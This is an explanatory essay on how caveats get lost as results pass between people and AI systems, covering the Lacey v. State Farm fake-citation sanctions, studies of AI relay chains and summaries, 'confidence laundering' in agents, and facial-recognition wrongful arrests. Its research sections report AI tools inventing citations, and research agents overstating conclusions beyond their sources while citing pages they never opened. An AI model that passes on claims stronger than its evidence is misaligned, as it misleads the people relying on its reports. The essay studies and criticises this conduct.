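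In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers passed on an AI result without a label saying where it came from. The case was between a policyholder and her insurer, and the judge had appointed a retired magistrate judge as special master to decide which documents the insurer could withhold. His order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) comes with sworn statements from the lawyers, so readers can trace how the material passed from person to person.

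Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the policyholder. In April 2025 a partner at Ellis George, busy with another trial, used Google Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool to research an outline for a brief. He emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and an associate there used it to draft the brief. About nine of the 27 legal citations in the filed brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

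Each lawyer gave a reason for not checking. The K&L Gates associate had once worked at Ellis George and took the outline's sources to be "true, accurate, and already cite checked". He verified the cases he had found himself. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft in general terms and presumed the final stage would include a citation check. Ellis George handled that stage, and its partner assumed somebody had done the check.

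Adding reviewers can make it more likely that nobody checks a document. Suppose a lawyer working alone checks the citations in a brief 80% of the time, so the brief goes unchecked 20% of the time. Now suppose three lawyers review it, and each checks only 30% of the time because they expect the others to do it. If they decide independently, nobody checks in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 of cases, or about 34%. These figures are invented to illustrate the effect.

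K&L Gates already had an AI policy. It blocked tools such as CoCounsel for lawyers who had not completed training, and neither of the two K&L Gates lawyers had access. But the policy only governed what staff typed into software, so it did not cover an outline emailed by a trusted colleague.

The special master could not confirm two of the citations and told the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they sent a revised brief without those two errors but with about half a dozen others. The covering email said that the references had been "inadvertently included". The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had been confident the problems were probably limited to those the special master had found. Nobody checked the other 25 citations before submitting the revised brief, even after a direct warning from its final reader.

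The special master rejected the briefs, refused the documents the policyholder wanted, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He had found the brief persuasive enough to look up its authorities, and wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. He thought that sending the outline to the other lawyers without disclosing its AI origins had put them "in harm's way", but he also blamed them for failing to check it.

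He accepted the sworn statements, although lawyers who face a penalty have an obvious interest in presenting what happened as an honest misunderstanding. It is less certain what a label would have changed. Lawyers must check their citations regardless of the source, and the Ellis George partner could not say whether the tools had made the mistakes or he had introduced some while copying. Still, the associate treated the outline differently from his own research because of where he thought it came from. If he had known that AI was involved, he would have had a reason to check the outline too.

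Many courts now ask filers to label AI-generated material. Hundreds of US judges have issued or amended orders and guidance on AI since the first standing order in 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). One of the stricter policies, from a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires anyone filing a document to identify the parts that AI generated, name the tools and certify that all citations have been verified as accurate (Law360, *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*).

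Such an order in effect adds the missing field to the form, but only at the last handoff. It might have worked in *Lacey*, because the partner who used the AI tools also signed the brief. If K&L Gates had signed instead, its lawyers could have declared in good faith that they had used no AI, and they would have had to do the citation check to find the problem.

### When it is right to leave a caveat out

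Not every lost caveat is a failure. A two-page summary of a 300-page file has to leave out nearly everything, including most of the doubts. If each reader had to weigh all the evidence again, there would be little point in asking a specialist to look at it first.

Many caveats also give the reader no information. Suppose half the claims in a set of reports are weak. If a careful writer hedges 80% of the weak claims and 20% of the strong ones, a hedged claim has an 80% chance of being weak. But if a nervous writer hedges everything to avoid blame, that chance is still 50%, and the reader has spent time on a hedge without learning anything. An editor does little harm by cutting an unspecific caveat, such as a remark that more research is needed, and Adams and colleagues note that the few caveats in health news are mostly of this kind.

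A sensible rule would be to keep a caveat if it could change what the reader does, but different readers do different things with the same result. In the invented shop theft, an investigator might reasonably look into a man who has a 10% chance of being the thief. If the dark, blurred still lowers his chance from 40% to 20%, the investigator will look into him anyway, so leaving out the note about the image makes no difference to the investigator. The same fall could decide whether a judge signs the warrant. The operator may know what the investigator needs, but cannot easily know who will read the result after that.

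## What happens when an AI system does the summarising between people?

In many offices the next reader now gets an AI summary instead of a colleague's own account. Speakers in the voice-message experiments lost caveats because they didn't think of them in time. An AI model should not lose them that way, because it has access to the whole document as it summarises. But it still has to select what to leave out, often without information about who will read the summary.

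### A hundred AI retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, built transmission chains in which every participant was an AI model. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries, and gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They told the model that the text came from an AI agent and instructed it, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier steps, then received the first copy's output with the same prompt, and so on down the chain. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each.

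The researchers tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) remained in the final text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and some kinds of detail lasted far longer than others.

| Kind of detail | Steps until half were gone |
|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | More than 100 |
| Votes, dates, people's names | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | 1 to 3 |
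| Hedges, and the arguments people made | 1 |

The name of the city survived in every chain. When the researchers asked the model at the end to write the story up for a human reader, it recovered almost none of what had been lost.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that losing hedges makes claims sound more certain, because the claims themselves remain. Their data fit at least as well with the claims being lost too. They tagged only two hedges, a councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor's acknowledgement of concerns about competing priorities. The arguments in the story disappeared as fast as the hedges did, and when people later read a version from the end of a chain, only 1% could identify the councillor who had voted against the plan. The model seems to have dropped the whole objection, so a reader would never learn that anyone had warned of rising costs,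 let alone become too sure that costs would overrun.

Another of their studies, which began with a text that set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, had a similar result. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off had fallen from 100% to 59%.

Readers of the library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly if they had the original and 42% if they had the relayed version. Those with the relayed version partly noticed the problem, rating the sufficiency of its information at 2.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.49 for the original.

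### Doubtful and confident texts end up alike

For their second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most hedged said that sweeteners "might be considered by some" as substitutes for sugar, and the most extreme called their power "mathematical fact". The originals scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had settled near 4.4, and the range had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

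The two most hedged texts became firmer by an average of 1.7 points, and the three most assertive became softer by about 2.3. Ghafouri and Ferrara take the larger drop as a sign that the model penalises overclaiming, but the assertive texts had also started further from 4.4. Either way, the relay removed differences in confidence, much as human retelling did in the voice-message experiments, rather than simply inflating confidence.

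In the voice messages, though, an experienced forecaster deserved more trust than one who was repeating a friend's tip, whereas the ten sweetener texts described the same evidence in different tones. The last of these texts called doubt about sweeteners "pure delusion", and a good editor would also have moved all ten towards one level of confidence. Testing whether AI relays erase differences that the evidence justifies would require starting with texts whose evidence differs.

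About 200 people then read one of the hedged texts and one of the assertive ones, either as originals or after the relay. Relaying raised the average credibility rating from 3.78 to 4.42 out of seven for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. These higher ratings may be due more to the originals, which were deliberately strange, than to anything special in AI prose. Readers of the relayed versions were no more willing to use sweeteners than readers of the originals.

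These results come from one model and one neutral prompt, which asked for the important parts and did not mention uncertainty. An office is also more likely to have three handoffs than a hundred. This difference matters little for the hedges, since half were gone after a single step, though that estimate is fragile because there were only two hedges. It matters more for the sweetener texts, which the researchers scored only at every tenth step, so the results don't show how much of the convergence happens in the first two or three steps.

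### What a single summary leaves out

Other researchers have tested the more ordinary case of one document and one summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- A finding about the people in a study becomes a finding about people in general.
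- The past tense becomes the present, so that a treatment that "reduced" pain now "reduces" it.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One paper reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. That sentence left out the caveats about the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

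Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. When they simply asked for a summary of each, broad conclusions appeared in 31 of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3. They also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries from the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. This is a demanding comparison because those experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might well have done worse than they did.

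The measure is also strict, since a summary that changes "was associated" to "is associated" counts as much as one that drops the dose and the age group. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had drawn the broader conclusions, not whether they were true.

Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested much newer ones on the harder task of writing a research report from many online sources. In the paper, "smoothing" means stating a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited sources warrant. For example, one report said that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, when the sources showed only that the method reduced it.

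The researchers measured smoothing by having AI agents search the cited documents for evidence that supported each main conclusion and for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. The researchers call a score of 3 or more material smoothing. On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

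These percentages are rough. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions, they gave the same score only 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with 62% of the judge's verdicts of material smoothing. The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the exact figures, because the same judge scored them all. But it differs from the earlier ranking, in which Claude models stayed closest to the originals, so it would be unwise to choose a summariser based on one test.

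Part of the cause is that these systems open few of the sources they cite. GPT 5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They relied on search results for the rest, and Luna's results were typically 585-character extracts. A limitation on page nine of an unopened paper is lost before the summarising starts. Scientists did something similar with the muscle-disease claim when they cited review articles without going back to the data.

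AI may also be removing caution from the documents themselves. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. Researchers' use of AI to polish their prose could explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in what the field publishes.

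### Does it help to ask for the caveats?

A vague instruction to be careful can make a model more likely to draw broad conclusions in its summaries. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to "introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled across the models they tried it on, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Reducing the randomness of the models' output worked better, and the odds were 76% lower at the lowest setting than at a typical one.

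Instructions that mention uncertainty directly have a better chance of preserving it. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three models to summarise 1,200 medical documents for the next clinician or rewrite them for the patient. The documents contained phrases such as "possible pneumonia". With no instruction about uncertainty, the models kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time and made about two in five of the statements definite. The researchers also tried telling the models to keep hedged statements hedged, but concluded that this was not enough to prevent the problem. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds found that the labelling software had correctly identified the diagnosis and its hedge in only 82% of the cases they checked.

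Singha Roy and colleagues learned more about why instructions fall short by having two of the models write their reports again, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, with the full text of the cited documents, or with both. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed.

| | GPT 5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
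| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone did much for Luna, but together they cut smoothing by more than half in both models. This makes sense, since a model cannot pass on a limitation that is missing from its search extracts, and may leave out one that is there unless it is prompted to include it. The improved reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals, so a tight word limit may reduce the benefit. Even with both changes, one in eight of the better model's conclusions was still too strong.

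The form of a caveat also affects whether it survives. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) studied the notes that AI agents store for later use, which software often compresses to save space. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims twice, with the doubt in brackets in one version and in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" in the other. A Claude model then had to compress eight notes at a time into 25 or 12 words. With Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of cases when it was in a labelled field and 14% when it was in brackets. With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%.

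Making the bracketed version longer did not help. Kwon proposed that a model treats a bracketed remark as phrasing it can cut, and a labelled field as content. But different features of the format helped the two models, so he does not claim to have found a single mechanism. An earlier trial with only ten claims, all about office work, had found almost no difference. The word limits were also very tight. Few people would ask for eight notes to be summarised in 12 words, and at that length the model often dropped the claim as well as the caveat.

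### Confidence laundering

A summariser can only keep the doubts that are passed to it. Many AI systems are now agents, which carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as web search. At each step, one part of the system gives the next a finished product, such as a search query or an answer. That product may show no sign that the decision behind it was uncertain, so the next part of the system can rely on it too much. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*.

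Suppose an agent has to choose between three search queries, and these are the probabilities it gives them.

| | Query A | Query B | Query C | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure choice | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query A |
| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query A |

The search tool receives query A whether the agent was sure of its choice or nearly tied between three options, so no calculation based on the query alone can distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues measure the loss with entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The entropy is 0.33 bits for the sure choice and 1.58 bits for the near-tie, almost exactly the maximum for three options. Once the agent has passed on only query A, the entropy is zero in both cases.

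The operator in the shop-theft case did the same thing by hand, so the investigator could not tell whether the second face on the list had scored almost as high as the first.

Shi and colleagues tested how much doubt different kinds of handoff preserve. They gave a small model, Qwen-1.5B, trivia questions that require facts from more than one source, and let it search the web. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers counted it as uncertain if its answers were spread across several meanings. They then tested how well a second program could pick out the uncertain cases from what the model passed on. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a random uncertain case above a random certain one. Guessing would give 0.5.

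| Passed on with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70% |
| A single score | 0.667 | 77% |
| A description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79% |
| Data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the model's answers counted as uncertain on nearly 80% of the questions by one of the paper's thresholds. A program that always answered "uncertain" might therefore have matched the first three rows. AUROC avoids this problem and gives the same order. But the test covered only one small model, and it used scattered answers as a proxy for unreliable ones, though a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times. It also measured whether a program could detect uncertainty, which is easier than using it to make a better decision.

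Shi and colleagues think a single score is too little because it warns the next reader without identifying the problem. In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, but the agent passes on only that Hans Zimmer wrote the music and was born in Germany. A low score would make the reader uneasy, but they would need a note about the second composer to know what to check. Nor can the reader tell from one number whether the question was ambiguous, which calls for asking the user what they meant, or the evidence was thin, which calls for another search. Scores from several steps are also hard to combine.

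Shi and colleagues prefer to pass on part of the model's internal state, which did best in the test. People can't read that, and the researchers accept that human readers would need a summary they can interpret. For a handoff between colleagues, the useful comparison is therefore between the score and the description in words, and the description did clearly better. In the human retelling chains, by contrast, numbers changed less than words did. A sentence describing the uncertainty may carry more information than a score at first, but also be easier to distort or cut as people pass it on.

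If the software loses track of uncertainty, people who receive the result later may not be able to recover it. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this point in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, with the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant whether the travel policy allows a laptop purchase for a contractor. The assistant finds rules about employees but very little about contractors. If the software records that gap, it can search again or warn the employee. Otherwise, a manager who reviews the case later sees a fluent answer with no sign of the gap.

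Xia and colleagues say that human governance cannot restore a signal lost in this way. That is slightly too strong for the laptop example, because the manager could open the policy and notice that it barely mentions contractors, though nothing in the answer would prompt them to look. The claim does hold for the near-tie between search queries, because there is no document to check unless the software kept a record of the queries it rejected.

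## Where did the warnings go in the facial recognition arrests?

Two real police cases closely resemble the invented shop theft. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, and a Florida deputy arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 for trying to lure a child. Both men were innocent, and both became suspects because of a facial recognition search. Their lawyers later traced how each result passed from the search to the judge.

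Those reconstructions come from complaints, in which plaintiffs set out their case. Plaintiffs may quote a police report word for word and, in the next paragraph, guess at what an email contained. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, so no trial tested his account, and Dillon's suit is still pending.

### Williams: a warning without a score

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security cameras filmed him from above, in a baseball cap, and never clearly showed his face. Five months later a detective sent a still from the video to an analyst in his department, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. The State Police ran a facial recognition search and sent back an "Investigative Lead Report" naming Williams.

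The ACLU, which represents Williams, reproduced the report's warning in his 2023 complaint. The warning, in bold capitals, was that the document was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause, and that police needed to investigate further before arresting anyone. The words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" were highlighted in red.

But the report gave no similarity score and left out the other candidates. According to the complaint, Detroit police never asked for either. The software had picked out the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence, but the state also held a newer photograph of him, which had not come up as a likely match. This was a reason to doubt the result, though it did not clear him, because a person's face and the lighting can differ between two photographs.

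A second detective took over the case in May 2019. He tried and failed to show photographs to people who had been in the shop during the theft. On 30 July he showed six photographs to a security consultant who had watched the video but had not been in the shop on the day of the theft. She picked Williams, and the detective wrote a request for an arrest warrant the same day.

The request read, "Facial recognition came back with a hit for suspect Robert Julian-Borchak Williams." It did not repeat the warning or mention the poor image, the expired licence or the missing score. It reported the consultant's choice without stating that she had not witnessed the theft.

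A sergeant whose job was mainly administrative then approved the request, the county prosecutor's office authorised it, and a magistrate issued the warrant. The detective did not send the video to the prosecutor or the magistrate, so neither could see how little of the thief's face was visible.

In September 2019, after the magistrate had issued the warrant, the department stopped using facial recognition for non-violent thefts. This was a strong caveat on all such results, but officers still acted on the one they already had. They arrested Williams outside his home the following January and held him for about 30 hours.

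James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, told the city's Board of Police Commissioners that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Williams's lawyers agreed, but they also blamed the department. They said that it had no facial recognition policy when the first detective requested the search, and that it never taught the second detective how to judge whether a lead was reliable.

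### Dillon: a score without a warning

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph a screen playing the security video. Dillon's lawyers believe the lead investigator sent these photographs, rather than stills from the video file, to nearby agencies in a bulletin. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, replied by email on 15 December.

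The investigator wrote in notes that the sergeant had submitted the photographs to a facial recognition program, and that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon."

In Dillon's amended complaint, the ACLU alleges that the email did not warn that the result was only a lead, and that the sergeant did not say how many candidates the search had returned, how they had scored or how poor the image was. The ACLU makes these allegations "upon information and belief", which means it believes them but does not yet have direct proof. It quotes the 93% figure from the investigator's notes, not from the email.

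This leaves some doubt about where the warning was lost. The sergeant may have left it out, as the complaint alleges, or he may have included it and the investigator may not have copied it into his notes. If the investigator left it out, the start of Dillon's case would look much more like Williams's. The email should show which happened if it becomes public.

More than seven months after the email, the investigator included the sentence about the 93% match in his warrant application. As the John Lennon example showed, such a score cannot be read as a probability, and its meaning depends on the software. The complaint's account of the search does not identify the software, so even a judge who knew how these scores work could not have looked up what 93% meant.

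Dillon's lawyers say that the application also left out things the investigator had learned from his own inquiries:

- Dillon had told him by phone that he lived in Fort Myers and had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that a scar ran from his hairline to his nose.
- The restaurant manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

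Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. A man is unlikely to be a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from his home, whereas a guilty man might also deny everything, and a car can avoid plate readers. None of this information came from the software, so even passing on all of the software's caveats would not have shown the judge how weak the case was.

A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail after his arrest, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

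### Who the agencies blame

The Jacksonville Beach police have said little in public. They pointed out that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and said that it alone decides whether to proceed. But prosecutors can only weigh the facts that the police give them.

T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said that if an officer brought him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office." This is consistent with the warning that one of his sergeants allegedly failed to send. The complaint names Waters as a defendant in his official capacity, along with the sergeant, the investigator and the city of Jacksonville Beach.

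The longest reply came from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, a face database that at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search as of 2022. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office said facial recognition results "are never 'matches'" and always require independent investigation. It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause and that only whoever made that finding was liable. It blamed the arrest on "a people problem", not its software. Biometric Update describes Pinellas as a defendant, but the amended complaint of July 2026 does not name it as one.

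Pinellas is right about the rule and may be partly right about the cause. It also said that Jacksonville Beach had agreed to send its officers for training before they used the system. But according to the complaint, the investigator did not run this search and received the result from a sergeant at another agency. A training requirement for people who use the software can miss an officer who only reads an email about the results. K&L Gates, one of the law firms in the *Lacey* case, had the same gap in its AI policy.

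### Would the missing half have helped?

The table compares what the two investigators had with what they wrote. The entries marked "alleged" rest on the lawyers' belief about what the email said.

| | Williams | Dillon |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Michigan State Police | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office |
| Warning that it was only a lead | Yes, in bold capitals | No (alleged) |
| Score | No | "93% match" |
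| Other candidates | No | No (alleged) |
| Words in the warrant request | "a hit" | "a 93% match on facial features" |

Williams's case gives little reason to think a warning would have prevented Dillon's arrest, since the Detroit detective had one and still sought a warrant. The Jacksonville Beach investigator also had access to a warning of a kind, because his department's written policy said that results from FACES were "strictly investigative leads".

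A score might not have prevented Williams's arrest either. A low one could have made the detective or the magistrate hesitate, but a high one would have made the request look stronger. The list of other candidates would probably have been more useful to both investigators, because it shows at a glance that the software found several people who looked like the suspect. Neither man's lawyers found any sign that police had asked for it.

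Both investigators could also have believed they were following the rules. The Michigan report called for further investigation but didn't specify what would count, and the Jacksonville Beach policy told officers to make their own "identity determination". Each investigator arranged a photo lineup, got the identification he expected and then requested a warrant. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably have read the policy as allowing this.

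### How a lineup can repeat the software's mistake

In a photo lineup, police show a witness a photo of the suspect alongside photos of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, that normally counts as new evidence, because the witness is relying on a memory the police did not have.

A face search weakens that reasoning, because an innocent man whom the software returns probably looks like the offender. Police then choose fillers who resemble that man rather than the offender, so the fillers will usually look less like the offender than he does. Even a witness who remembers the offender well may pick the innocent man because, of the six, he looks most like the offender.

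These figures are invented. Suppose that, based on the search alone, the suspect has an even chance of being guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. In an ordinary lineup, where police found the suspect through something other than his face, witnesses pick an innocent suspect 6% of the time. When the innocent suspect is a lookalike found by software, witnesses pick him 50% of the time.

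| How police found the suspect | Chance of guilt before the lineup | Chance of guilt after the witness picks him |
|---|---|---|
| Not by his face | 50% | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.06) = 92% |
| By a face search | 50% | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.50) = 58% |

The witness says the same thing in both cases, perhaps with the same confidence. A judge who doesn't know that the lineup began with a face search would naturally treat the second case like the first, and even a judge who knows may do the same unless someone explains why the two pieces of evidence are connected.

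In Detroit the consultant could add even less, because she had no memory of the thief. She brought a still from the security video and compared it with the six photographs, much the same task the software had already done. According to Williams's complaint, a detective had told her beforehand about a facial recognition match, and both detectives stood close by while she chose.

The restaurant manager in Dillon's case was a better witness in one respect, because she said she had seen the suspect several times and so may have known his face well. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of her choice. But more than two months had passed, and after showing her the six photographs one by one, an officer had let her see them all at once, which makes it easier for a witness to pick the closest match. Her statement that the suspect was a regular was also evidence against his being Dillon.

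The warrant application said that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". This was literally true, but it made the two identifications sound independent, when the facial recognition result had determined who was in the lineup.

Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face search results. They say a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs in more than half of these cases. That share does not measure how often witnesses choose wrongly in such lineups, because police may drop the case when a witness rejects the suspect, and then there is no wrongful arrest to count.

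The problem extends beyond formal lineups. In two of the other cases the lawyers list, Nijeer Parks's in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer's in Maryland, an officer confirmed the match by eye. An officer comparing two similar faces can catch an obvious mismatch but will have trouble spotting a good lookalike. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as a payment record, a phone's location or a fingerprint, would be better corroboration. In Dillon's case, the suspect seems to have ordered by phone app, so police could have asked McDonald's for mobile order records, but his lawyers believe nobody did.

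### Three other handoffs

Willie Lynch's case began in 2015, when undercover Jacksonville detectives bought $50 worth of crack cocaine and photographed the seller. According to Dillon's complaint, the Sheriff's Office ran the poor-quality photograph through FACES, which returned Lynch as a low-confidence match. An analyst still sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and described him as the likely offender. The analyst testified before trial that the software had put one star beside Lynch's name and that she did not know how many stars were possible.

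Lynch says the match was false, but his arrest, unlike those of Williams and Dillon, has not been shown to be wrongful. A jury compared him with the photographs and convicted him, and a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction in *Lynch v. State* (2018). Lynch had argued that prosecutors should have given him the pictures of the other candidates. The court answered that he could not show any of them looked like the seller, though he could hardly have shown this without seeing the pictures.

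Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, sought her arrest for bank fraud. Police said in March 2026 that the neighbouring West Fargo department had run a face search and passed on a report naming her as a possible suspect. A Fargo detective then compared pictures of her with the bank's footage and judged that the face, build and hair matched. This comparison relied on the same kind of evidence as the face search, but it turned her from a possible suspect into the accused. Her bank records later placed her in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

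In Jason Killinger's case, a casino ran the search rather than the police. In 2023, software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger, a customer, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger alleges in a lawsuit that security staff told a police officer about a "100% match", and that the officer arrested him although he had identification in his own name. Fingerprints showed that he was not the banned man. A usage warning in a police department's policy does not oblige a casino to attach one when it calls the police.

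### How often does this happen?

The broadest investigations come from the *Washington Post*. *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition use. It found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after the software picked them out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

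This is good evidence that Detroit and Jacksonville Beach were not unusual in ignoring their own warnings. But the *Post* counted each department once, however many times it had done this, so the result does not mean that 65% of facial recognition arrests lack other evidence.

The 23 departments were not a random sample either. Departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than the rest, which would make the finding an underestimate. Or they may use the software more and so have more chances to make mistakes. Even if the sample were random, 15 out of 23 would be compatible with a true share from about 45% to 80%.

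Police can arrest the right person even without independent evidence, because the top candidate in a search with a good photograph is often the right one. To calculate an error rate, a researcher would need to know how many people police had arrested after a face search and how many were innocent. Nobody has either number for the United States.

The *Post*'s earlier investigation, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), helps explain why. Departments in 15 states gave its reporters records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that had used the software. Police had routinely failed to tell the people they arrested that they had used it. Police reports often said that officers had identified someone "through investigative means", or credited a witness or an officer with the identification. In Miami, where searches had led to at least 186 arrests,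 the reporters found that only about 1 in 16 of those arrested had learned of the software's role.

Here the provenance label was missing, as it was when the judge in the invented case read that "police identified the suspect". Some departments leave it out because they consider a search result only a lead, like an anonymous tip, so the case against the suspect should rest on what police found afterwards and the lead need not appear. That is reasonable when officers later find a stolen watch in the suspect's house, but not when the only later evidence is a lineup, because nobody can judge the lineup properly without knowing how the suspect came to be in it.

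A person who doesn't know about the search is also unlikely to challenge it or to appear on a list of known errors. The list also favors people who can show they were elsewhere. Dillon lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and according to his complaint Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft. Someone who was home alone near the shop would find it much harder to prove a mistake. If he pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence, his case would count in the statistics as a success for the software.

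An arrest can also take years to become public. Dillon's complaint gives the month of arrest and the month of first public report for six cases that emerged after his arrest.

| Person arrested | Arrest | First public report | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevis Williams | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 |
| Beau Burgess | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 |
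| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 |
| Christopher Gatlin | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 |

Any count of recent cases will therefore be too low for some time. The complaint's list may also have gaps, since it omits the cases of Killinger and Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Kentucky.

Fifteen known cases could reflect a very low error rate or an alarming one. Suppose police had made 100,000 arrests after face searches and every wrongful one had become known. The error rate would be 0.015%. If they had made only 1,000 such arrests and 19 out of 20 wrongful ones had remained unknown, it would be 30%. Both sets of assumptions are extreme, but public records don't support a much narrower range.

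The known cases show that warnings sometimes fail and are useful for studying how, but they can't show how often warnings work, because the many cases in which an officer read the warning, checked an alibi and moved on to someone else may be missing. Even the known failures may be unrepresentative. Lawyers choose to bring suits in which police ignored obvious evidence of innocence, so careful investigations that still ended in the wrong arrest may be missing too. Dillon's lawyers blame automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and too little on other evidence, but experiments can test that better than lawsuits can.

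### What the Kentucky judge decided

Osorio's case led to a ruling on what police may do with an uncorroborated match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, accusing him of relying solely on facial recognition. Osorio alleges that the Florence police also had a policy that facial recognition results were only leads.

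On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. As ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also refused to grant the detective qualified immunity at this stage, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

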